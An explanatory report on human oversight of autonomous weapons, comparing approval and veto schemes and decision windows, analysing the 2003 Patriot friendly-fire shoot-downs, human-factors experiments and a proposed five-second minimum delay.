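# Decision Time and Default Actions for Human Operators of Autonomous Weapons

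## How a weapon engagement is decided and where a person can intervene

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack a target without further action by a human operator. Many of these systems, and many less autonomous ones, still let an operator approve or stop an attack. The operator has limited time to do so, because an incoming missile will soon reach the ship it is aimed at, and a vehicle in the open will eventually reach cover. The *decision window* is the time between the system's proposal to attack and the moment when the operator's answer can no longer take effect. The *default action* is what the system does if the window closes without an answer. It can either attack or hold fire, and its designers have to choose which before anyone knows what the target will be.

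Weapons with some of this independence are about eighty years old. The first that the United States mass-produced was the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo that homed on German U-boats by sound from May 1943, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, and then the prospect of atomic bombers over American cities, pushed the US military to automate the tracking of aircraft and the pairing of targets with weapons. By the 1980s, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air defence systems could run the whole process under human supervision. In Ukraine, drones now fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Defining Autonomy* (2026), and software that recognises targets automatically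 is routine there.

### The engagement sequence

An *engagement* is an attack on one chosen target, from the decision to fire until impact or abort. It comes at the end of a longer series of steps that soldiers call the detect-to-engage sequence, or the kill chain.

People make the first decisions before any sensor has detected anything. A commander deploys a ship or drone and sets the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against what the force may fire. The commander may also give *prior authorisation*, which is advance permission to attack a class of targets within a stated area and time. Someone then activates the weapon or switches it into an automatic mode. Refusing at this stage prevents every engagement that might have followed, but the person deciding has not yet seen a target.

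Next, a radar, camera or microphone detects something, but the operator has nothing to approve yet. Software then joins successive detections into a track, which has a position, course and speed. The operator can discard a false track or point a second sensor at a doubtful one.

Identification is the step at which a track is classified as an enemy, a friend or a civilian. The evidence may be a transponder reply, a flight profile, a heat signature that matches an entry in a target library, or the response to a radio challenge. If an operator relabels the track as friendly, the sequence ends before anyone fires. Errors are common, and having a person at this step does not guarantee the right label. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces, and that human operators made most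 of the misidentifications.

At weapon assignment, the system or the crew chooses a launcher, a munition and a time to fire. The proposal is then complete, with a weapon, a target and a firing time, and the decision window opens. The operator can approve the proposal, change it or order the weapon to hold fire. With many weapons, the window closes when the weapon fires.

If a munition carries a data link, the operator can still recall it in flight by ordering it to turn away, until it is too close to the target for the order to take effect. A fire-and-forget missile, which homes on its target unaided after launch, cannot be recalled. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons, describes a future air-to-air missile that would switch on its own seeker after launch, find an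 aircraft by computer vision and dive at it, with nobody able to overrule it. He places the human judgement in that case earlier, with the commander who authorised force and the operator who launched the missile. After impact, a person can only assess the damage and decide whether to fire again.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons for use in international forums (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The United States has its own definitions, three of which are relevant here, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). This document, better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version.

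- An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and terminate engagements before unacceptable levels of damage occur, including when the weapon fails.
- A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is one that, once activated, should engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

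The directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether the weapon or a person selects the target. Its glossary treats target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not, so a weapon ordered to hunt any tank of that model is autonomous even though a person wrote the orders. A semi-autonomous weapon can still find individual targets within a group that a person has chosen. The CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, counts as semi-autonomous because a person chooses the group of vehicles to attack. It releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds an armoured vehicle with its own sensors, and the targets can be spread across 15 acres when the bomb is released from high altitude.

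A semi-autonomous weapon may also detect, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank those already selected and time the shot. The operator may contribute little more than the choice of target, and none of the three definitions sets a minimum time for making it. Their only reference to timing is the phrase about unacceptable damage, which defines the supervisor's chance to intervene in terms of harm rather than seconds.

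The glossary also has a term for one of the two errors a weapon and its operator can make together. An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including excessive collateral damage. The broader term *wrongful engagement* covers any attack on something that should not have been attacked, including a target that an operator deliberately picked but misidentified. The opposite error is a *missed engagement*, a failure to attack something that should have been attacked. The glossary has no name for this error, but its entry on "failure" includes a related caveat that reducing the risk of failure does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

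These definitions come from the 2023 directive. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS wants the new text to count any software that selects targets and directs munitions as a weapon system, arguing that target selection is moving from the drone to the program that commands it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update instead. Senator Ruben Gallego, in a published letter, warned the department against curtailing operators' judgement over the use of force. Terms are used inconsistently even within the CSIS paper, which states both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

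### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion uses different terms, borrowed from control engineering. With a human *in the loop*, the system performs a step and waits for the person to act before continuing. With a human *on the loop*, the system can sense, select and fire by itself while a person watches and can abort. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active.

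Terms like "human in the loop" are so familiar that officials mistake them for policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* includes a US colonel's incorrect statement that Pentagon policy requires a human in the decision cycle. The directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander may exercise well before the shot. Horowitz reports that its drafters left out "human in the loop" on purpose. He would drop the loop terms because they suggest a continuous oversight that even ordinary guided missiles do not have, and because a human can be "in the loop" of a campaign without being in the loop of any one attack. He is right about what the directive says, but he helped write the policy and wants the military to field more autonomy, so he has an interest in the looser reading.

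The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" also conflate how long the operator has to respond with what the weapon does if the operator doesn't respond. Suppose one operator has eight seconds to approve a strike and another has five minutes to veto one. The first is in the loop and the second is on it, so by those labels the first has firmer control. Yet the second has enough time to look at the target again and call a colleague, while the first may only have time to press the button. If jamming cuts both operators off, the weapon waiting for approval does not fire, and the weapon waiting for a veto does. In this example, the label "in the loop" is a good guide to what the weapon does without a response, but a poor guide to how much thought went into a response.

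An older scale makes finer distinctions. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studying remote control of undersea vehicles, ranked ten ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts on its own, without having to inform anyone. Three middle levels describe most of the weapons at issue.

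| Level | What the system does | Usual loop label | Nearest class in the directive | If the operator stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | No attack |
| 6 | Acts unless the human vetoes within a set time | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Attack |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | Out of the loop | Autonomous | Attack, with no chance to object |

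A weapon at level 5 follows an *approval scheme*, in which it attacks only if the operator approves, while a weapon at level 6 follows a *veto scheme*, in which it attacks if the operator does not respond. In the 1978 version of level 6, the computer informs the human in plenty of time to stop the action. When Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in 2000, they gave the human a restricted time to veto.

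The definition of Level 5 sets no time limit for approval, but in combat approval is useful only if it comes before an incoming missile strikes or a target vehicle disappears into a town. An approval scheme therefore has a decision window, just as a veto scheme does.

The classifications in each row of the table match only roughly. A weapon can operate at different levels in different steps, such as level 7 for tracking aircraft and level 5 for firing. A fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous if a person chose its target, even though nobody can stop it after launch.

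### A missile and a vehicle

Two cases show how differently the same sequence can run.

In the ship case, an anti-ship missile is closing on a warship. It flies low, so the ship's radar detects it late, and the crew has a few minutes at best and perhaps only seconds. One of the ship's last defences is a rapid-fire gun such as the Phalanx, which the US Navy has deployed since 1980. An operator normally controls the gun directly. Horowitz explains that when more threats arrive than a person can follow, the operator can switch on an automatic mode that engages them faster than any human could. Because the operator is on board, jamming is unlikely to cut the connection to the gun. An operator who doesn't respond is more likely to be overloaded, unsure or hurt.

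If the contact is a missile and the gun does not fire, much of the crew may die, including the operator. Firing at a real missile uses some ammunition, but firing is dangerous if the contact is something else. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, with enemy gunboats around it and a commercial air route nearby, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board.

In the vehicle case, a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target) has found a vehicle on a road. Its software classes the vehicle as military, but civilians may be inside. The people responsible are many kilometres away. CSIS reports that a typical strike in Ukraine with a single small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an operator watching the sensor feeds and a commander who decides whether to engage. They all depend on a radio link that jamming, a hill, distance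 or the curve of the earth can break. Such a break is called a *lost link*. If no reply reaches the drone, the people responsible may have deliberately refused the strike, or they may never have received the question.

The time to decide is also more flexible here, because the munition can circle until its fuel or battery runs low, and its camera can view the vehicle again on each circuit. The vehicle may escape during the wait, but that is usually a smaller loss than a ship and its crew. A later strike may also make up for the escape, whereas a strike on a family car cannot be undone.

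The United States once came close to fielding a weapon that would have carried out this kind of hunt without contact with an operator. The military developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but according to CNAS, Defense Department leaders declined to field it because the risk of hitting the wrong thing grew with the area and length of the search. A data link to an operator could have addressed this concern, but it would have raised the price and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

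Either case can differ from the usual pattern. If the vehicle is a rocket launcher minutes from firing on a barracks, waiting could lead to as many deaths as it would aboard the ship. If the ship's radar contact is climbing slowly along a civil air route, the crew has more time than it fears and more reason to use it.

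## Approval schemes and veto schemes

Approval and veto schemes differ only when the operator doesn't answer before the decision window closes. In that case, the weapon holds fire under an approval scheme and attacks under a veto scheme. If the operator answers in time, the weapon follows the answer under either scheme. A late answer has the same effect as no answer, so an operator who answers late can get the opposite of what they decided.

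| What the operator does | Approval scheme | Veto scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes in time | Attack | Attack |
| Says no in time | No attack | No attack |
| Does not answer | No attack | Attack |
| Says yes too late | No attack | Attack |
| Says no too late | No attack | Attack |

Suppose an operator receives 100 proposals, approves 70, refuses 20 and does not answer the other 10. The weapon attacks 70 times under an approval scheme and 80 times under a veto scheme. The difference is the 10 unanswered proposals, but this assumes that the operator behaves the same way under both schemes, which may not be true. An operator who doubts a target under an approval scheme can wait, and the weapon will not attack, whereas under a veto scheme the same operator has to object, perhaps before there is any evidence to justify an objection.

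Approval and veto schemes can use identical hardware, such as a console with a picture of the target, a countdown timer and a single button. Under an approval scheme, the button means "fire", and the proposal lapses if the operator has not pressed it when the timer reaches zero. Under a veto scheme, the button means "stop", and the weapon fires at zero unless the operator has pressed it. An operator who trained under the approval scheme and acts out of habit under the veto scheme will cancel attacks they mean to order and permit attacks they mean to reject.

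### Modes on Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx

The US Army's Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, can use either scheme. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts the engagement. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, which leaves a short time to veto even an approved shot. This description comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the accidents of 2003.

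One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the company had adapted the automatic mode's engagement logic from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A commander facing a nuclear salvo will accept a high risk of error. Patriot operates much lower, in more cluttered airspace where it is easier to misidentify objects, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using it in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, because engagements against Iraqi ballistic missiles were too fast and complex for operators to handle step by step. Despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, the Army came out of that war confident in the mode. Hawley's main complaint is that once a crew selects it, they have few opportunities to influence what the system engages.

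The Navy's Aegis system, which controls the air defence missiles on cruisers and destroyers, gives crews finer control. They can write *doctrine statements*, rules that tie a response to a track's speed, altitude, range, heading and identification. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes four settings in *Army of None* (2018). In the most automated, Auto-Special, the ship launches at any track that fits an active statement unless someone intervenes, for example by ordering hold fire. The setting below it, Auto SM, is an approval scheme despite its name, because a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship.

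The Phalanx gun can search for a target, track it, fire and assess the result by itself. In automatic mode it fires on contacts whose speed and course meet its criteria, and the operator can stop it with a hold-fire control. In manual mode the system recommends firing and the operator gives the command. A missile is so close by the time it comes within the gun's range that the crew's main decision is whether to switch to automatic mode.

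### Weapons control orders

Air defence crews also need a rule for aircraft they cannot identify. Higher command sets this rule with a *weapons control order*. US doctrine has three such orders.

| Order | What the crew may fire on | Unidentified aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything they have not identified as friendly | May fire |
| Weapons tight | Only what they have identified as hostile | Hold fire |
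| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order | Hold fire |

The weapons control order determines who bears the risk of a failed identification. A crew under weapons free may shoot down a friendly aircraft because its broken transponder keeps them from identifying it as friendly, while a crew under weapons tight may let an enemy aircraft through because they cannot confirm that it is hostile.

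Weapons control orders apply alongside the approval or veto scheme. Under weapons free and a veto scheme, the system will attack an aircraft if neither the aircraft nor the operator replies. Under weapons tight and an approval scheme, it will attack only if the aircraft is positively identified as hostile and the operator approves.

Even the stricter orders leave two gaps. Weapons tight protects an aircraft only while it is unidentified, so if the software wrongly classifies it as a hostile missile, the order no longer prevents the crew from firing. Crews may also defend themselves under any of the three orders, so a crew that believes a missile is flying at it may fire even under weapons hold.

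### The British Tornado

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Early on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A nearby Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles. Its software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing both men on board.

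The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world and were broad enough that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could contact its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery. The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from the wider air picture, not that the weapon fired by itself.

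According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had "about one minute" to decide. Advocates of tighter limits on autonomous weapons often repeat a shorter figure, under ten seconds, which comes from Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), an earlier report than *Patriot Wars*. *Looking Back* gives no source for the number and uses the Tornado as an example of how little time crews have against ballistic missiles, although the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The two figures could measure different intervals, perhaps one from first detection and the other from the moment the track became a threat, but neither document states when its count begins. The British figure deserves more weight because it comes from a formal inquiry with access to the flight recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries. The inquiry also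 found that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed.

Accounts differ on which scheme the battery was using. In the British account, the crew decides and launches, as in semi-automatic mode. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports a belief that the 2003 shoot-downs happened in automatic mode, and Hawley's account of the aftermath also suggests this. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, describes Patriot's operating protocol during the war as "largely automatic". In either mode, the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and an approval scheme offers little protection when the operator has learned to approve engagements.

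Nobody faced punishment. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

### The Navy F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could still detect and classify a target, but it could not launch a missile until someone returned a launcher to ready status. In effect, this added an approval step to a veto scheme.

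Lieutenant Nathan White flew an F/A-18 from the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. According to UPI (2003), he listed avoiding American Patriots among his top concerns about flying over Iraq in his last email home. On 2 April he was near Karbala when a Patriot system indicated an incoming ballistic missile. Hawley writes that this was a false track produced by electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a possible engagement, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor activated its seeker near the false track's predicted position and homed on White's aircraft.

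The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different version, based on a summary from Central Command. Two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile. The second battery concluded that it and the unit it was defending were the target, and the matching reports made everyone more confident. The command centre then ordered two missiles launched, whereas in Hawley's version nobody ordered a shot.

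Hawley's version is more specific and explains how an order to prepare could result in a missile launch. His team also read inquiry documents and interviewed people at Fort Bliss, the home of the Army's air defence school. But he had been warning the Army against the automatic mode since 1992, and this version supports his case. The Post was paraphrasing a summary, and "ordered the launch" could be shorthand for the order that Hawley quotes.

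If Hawley is right, the standby arrangement met the usual test for an approval scheme, because nothing could fire until a person acted, and a person did act, but the tactical director did not consent to the attack. To consent, an operator must know that the action will release a weapon and must intend to attack that target. The director did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and he did not yet intend to attack. If the crew that shot down the Tornado was operating in semi-automatic mode, they met part of this standard. They knew they were firing and they chose the track, but they consented on false information because they believed it was a missile.

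The director's order also applied to the launchers rather than to any particular target. Once it removed the block on them, the automatic mode applied to whatever track the system held at that moment. A safer design would require a separate command to fire after the launchers become ready, or switch the battery to semi-automatic mode whenever the launchers come off standby.

The director still had time for a veto after the launch. An Army board of inquiry decided that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, and recommended reprimanding him for not doing so. Hawley calls this judgment hindsight bias. The director believed that a ballistic missile was on its way, so he had little reason to stop an interceptor, even one whose launch had surprised him. Central Command's spokeswoman later told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

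The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, responded by requiring the units to get its specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since there is often too little time to get permission to fire at a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so the rule was not tested in that war. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

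Patriot engaged all nine enemy missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. The other two of the 11 engagements by US units were the two shoot-downs, a fratricide rate of 18 percent. The board concluded that a largely automatic protocol suits heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties, and it recommended more operator control.

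The Army followed that advice in part, adding oversight of engagement decisions and teaching operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2007 that friendly-fire shots and the conditions that cause them were still too frequent when the Army tested new software and a larger command post in 2006. He attributed much of this to training. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever mode it is in.

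### Experiments on consent and exception

The Patriot accidents show how each kind of control can fail, but two cases are too few to tell which fails more often. Researchers in aviation and robotics have studied the same choice, calling an approval scheme *management by consent* and a veto scheme *management by exception*.

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter tested whether people who must consent to a machine's actions know what they are consenting to. In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction contained incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out incorrectly. Pilots often missed the problem and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They missed the automation's errors most often,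 particularly when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system and the difficulty of predicting its next action. The tactical director near Karbala made a similar mistake when he expected his order only to prepare the launchers, but it also fired one.

The experiment had no veto condition, so it cannot show whether pilots would have caught more or fewer errors under a veto scheme. Pilots also have good reason to trust the controllers who gave the instructions, and nobody was trying to deceive the pilots. An operator assessing a target, by contrast, faces an enemy who may be hiding or posing as a civilian.

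Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper compared approval and veto schemes directly in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity in the Supervisory Control of Multiple Simulated Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2002). Twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated drones in a target-finding task. Each participant worked with manual control, management by consent (approval) and management by exception (veto). The computer's advice was always right for one group and right 95 percent of the time for the other, though participants did not know this beforehand. Participants performed clearly better with management by consent than with either alternative. The effects on workload, trust and awareness of the situation depended on the number of drones and the reliability of the advice.

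This is the most direct evidence in favour of approval schemes, but it comes from a small sample. The advice was wrong only one time in 20, so the participants had few errors to catch. They also controlled at most four drones. The advantage might shrink or reverse with 40, because an approval scheme requires the operator to attend to every proposal. The study was also a simulation, in which a wrong answer only lowered the participant's score.

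Someone working under a veto scheme also has to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this problem for a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would intervene only in exceptional cases. They trained four active air traffic controllers, a flight dispatcher and an airline pilot in the future rules, then gave them a problem to solve jointly on a drawn radar picture. Two streams of traffic were crossing when an aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude. It had last reported that it was starting to climb, so nobody knew its height. The participants also didn't know whether it would land at the nearest airport or continue to its home base.

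One controller proposed taking control of all incoming aircraft and spacing them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be a "mad scramble" and would waste airspace. The group considered making every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance, but expected this to produce too many messages. Controlling only the leading aircraft might push them into the ones behind. A general warning would be little use when nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. In the end, one member of the group asked whether they had to do anything at all.

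Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who intervenes early has little evidence to justify the disruption and has to involve many aircraft, because it is not yet clear which are in danger. Waiting brings better evidence but uses up the time needed to act on it. They argue that neither training nor a threshold alarm can remove the problem, since the alarm will usually go off too early or too late. They prefer a machine that continuously reports how much difficulty it is having, so the supervisor can investigate a problem before taking over.

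A weapon operator under a veto scheme faces a similar dilemma, since a quick veto may let a real missile through and a slow one may come after the weapon has fired. But the study had six participants, no comparison with management by consent and no hard time limit, so it cannot show how often people intervene too late. Its controllers also had a harder choice in one respect, because they had to devise a response and decide how many aircraft to include, while an operator with a hold-fire button only has to decide whether to press it.

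In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) recommend approval as the normal scheme for weapons. They argue that it keeps operators engaged and reduces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. They make an exception for cases where there is almost no time to respond, such as defence against hypersonic weapons. Their essay proposes tests of these ideas but reports no results.

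### Approving a batch or a mode

In a saturation attack, an enemy sends so many missiles at once that an operator cannot approve every shot separately. Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation in this case. He also warns that operators who distrust the system too much can hold it back when it must act fast.

One compromise is batch approval, in which the system proposes a list of targets and the operator accepts the list with one action, then can veto individual entries. This saves time because the operator thinks less about each target. With 12 tracks and one minute, the operator has an average of five seconds per track. If 11 of them are obviously missiles and the twelfth is an airliner, the operator may approve all 12 because the other 11 are clear.

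Operators can also approve a mode. When a crew switches Patriot to automatic or activates an Aegis doctrine statement, someone approves a rule once, and every later shot under that rule falls under a veto scheme. People disagree about whether this form of prior authorisation is morally enough. It can also be hard to know what the rule covers. A commander who authorises automatic fire at ballistic missiles has authorised it at any track the software classifies as a ballistic missile, including tracks it misclassifies, as happened near Karbala.

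The same difficulty affects the otherwise sensible idea of putting fast missiles under a veto scheme and aircraft under an approval scheme. Both aircraft lost in 2003 had been misclassified as missiles, so they would have fallen under the veto scheme. Even a classifier that mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 4,500 would have produced about nine false missiles over the 41,000 sorties of that war, as many as the real missiles that Patriot engaged.

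Approval of a mode can also outlast the situation that justified it. The Patriot batteries were still in automatic mode when the tactical director gave his order, and he may have forgotten that they were. A system could return to semi-automatic mode after a set time unless the crew renewed its approval. But the automatic mode might then lapse just before a missile attack that left the crew no time to approve each shot.

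## How much time a decision needs and how much there is

Whether a crew has time to approve each shot depends on how three lengths of time compare. *Available time* is how long the crew has before an answer stops being useful, for example because a missile has hit the ship or a vehicle has reached a town. *Needed time* is how long a particular person takes to understand a proposal well enough to judge it. *Granted time*, or the decision window, is how long the system waits for an answer.

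Available time depends mostly on physics and the enemy. Needed time depends on the operator, the display and how confusing the scene is. Engineers and commanders choose granted time, and they can set it too short or too long. A console might give an operator ten seconds to judge a vehicle that will stay in the open for five minutes, or show a 60-second countdown for a missile that will arrive in 40 seconds.

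Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to judge a target, but the system allows only 10. If the situation leaves 60 seconds to act, lengthening the decision window solves the problem. If it leaves only 15, no usable window will be long enough. Either someone has to make the judgement earlier, by choosing a mode or giving prior authorisation, or the outcome depends on the default action.

Writers on this subject often give a number of seconds without saying which of these times they mean. The two conflicting figures for the Tornado shoot-down may be an example.

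### A time budget for the ship

The following time budget for the ship case uses illustrative round numbers, not data from a real ship. A missile flies at 300 metres per second, just under the speed of sound. It stays low, so the ship's radar first detects it 25 km away. It will arrive about 83 seconds after detection, but the crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. The radar needs time to form a reliable track, the interceptor needs time to reach the missile, and the crew wants enough time left to fire again if the first shot misses.

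| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detection to impact | 83 s | 25 s |
| Forming a track | −10 s | −10 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −20 s | −20 s |
| Reserve for a second shot | −15 s | −15 s |
| Left for the operator | 38 s | None (20 s short) |

Against the slower missile, the decision window can open when the missile is 22 km away and has to close when it is 10.5 km away, which leaves at most 38 seconds. In that time, the operator has to notice the alert, find the track on the screen, decide and press the button. Calling a superior for permission would use up more of it.

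Against the faster missile, the crew would have no time to decide even if it gave up the second shot, because tracking and the interceptor's flight take 30 seconds and the missile arrives in 25. The ship would have to detect this missile more than 45 km away to give the crew any time to decide, and 83 km away to give it the same 38 seconds. A low-flying missile at that distance is below the horizon for the ship's own radar, so an aircraft or another ship would have to detect it first.

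These results depend on the time allowances as well as on the missile. Twenty seconds is generous for an interceptor that meets the slower missile 4.5 km from the ship. If the flight took 5 seconds, the operator would have 53 seconds to decide against the slower missile but would still be 5 seconds short against the faster one. Giving up the second shot at the faster missile would then leave 10 seconds to decide. That is a bad trade if the contact is certainly a missile, but may be a good one if it could be an airliner. Shortening the tracking time would also give the operator longer to decide, but with a less reliable track to judge.

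The operator may have to spend those seconds working out whether the contact is a missile. In December 2024, a US Navy ship in the Red Sea shot down an American Super Hornet after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine. Both crew members ejected safely.

By the same arithmetic, the operator of the loitering munition has much more time. If the vehicle is 5 km from a town and driving towards it at 60 km/h, it will be in the open for 300 seconds. Allowing 30 seconds for the munition's dive leaves the operator 270 seconds, seven times as long as in the slower ship case, so a limit of only ten seconds would be one that a person chose.

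### A five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US AI policy advocacy group, proposed that Congress set a minimum decision window. Its "Human in the Loop Delay Minima" would require at least five seconds to pass before an autonomous lethal engagement.

The proposal has two exceptions. Operational commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, as long as Congress was notified. The group compares this requirement to the existing notification rules for covert action and cyber operations. The minimum also would not apply to defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay.

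Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a later essay by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, gives examples of the excluded systems. Trophy and Iron Fist protect armoured vehicles by destroying incoming rockets and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds. Other systems shoot down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds within seconds of detecting them. Viteznik would apply the minimum to non-time-critical lethal decisions about people, vehicles, ships and aircraft. She urges Congress to act but names no bill.

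With these exclusions, the rule would change little in either the ship case or the vehicle case. The ship would be exempt because it is defending itself against an incoming missile, and the loitering munition can already wait for minutes. The rule would matter most for hurried decisions about people or platforms. In Viteznik's example, a naval intelligence officer's console identifies, with 94 percent confidence, a fast attack boat closing on an aircraft carrier's escort group. The officer authorises the strike without time to ask what could be wrong in the other 6 percent. A boat travelling at 40 knots covers about 100 metres in five seconds, so a short delay would add very little risk for the ships.

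Viteznik accepts that a delay could put the United States at a disadvantage if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed. She considers a five-second delay acceptable, partly because slow data links already delay many American systems. But she writes that the supervisory windows on Aegis and Patriot are in the "low single-digit seconds". If that is right, five seconds is longer than the windows on two of the main systems in service, and they would need an exclusion or frequent waivers.

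A more serious weakness of the exclusion for incoming munitions is that someone or something has to decide that the target is a munition. Both Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 began with a false report of an incoming missile, so a rule that exempts defence against missiles would probably have exempted them, even though the group relies on those accidents to argue for the rule.

The proposal also leaves the default action unsettled. The group says the minimum would make semi-autonomous operation the legal baseline, which implies that an operator must approve each attack. But a veto scheme with a five-second countdown would also meet the minimum, so a statute would have to specify whether it requires approval or a veto.

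The proposal also does not limit how many engagements one operator can supervise at once, so an operator with ten simultaneous five-second windows would have half a second for each target.

### The evidence behind the number

Americans for Responsible Innovation bases the five seconds on studies of drivers and soldiers. It concludes from the driver study that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that extra time helps less after about seven. The later essay adds an upper limit of ten seconds from the soldier study, and Viteznik argues that waiting longer has real drawbacks. Five seconds falls between the three-second minimum and the ten-second limit.

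*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) examined how quickly the driver of an automated car could understand the traffic before taking back control. Thirty-four people watched 24 animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car in the middle lane with four or six other cars around it. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each one, the participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road from memory and marked whether each was moving slower than their own car, faster, or at the same speed. Two groups saw the same final scene after different viewing times, which helped separate the effect of time from the difficulty of the scene.

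Participants' counts of the cars stopped improving noticeably at about 7 seconds, and their placement of them at about 12. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest time tested. Seven seconds is therefore a reasonable limit for the counting task, but too short for the other two. The difference matters for a drone operator who has to judge where a vehicle is going by watching a road through a camera. It may matter less in air defence, where the console displays a track's speed as a number.

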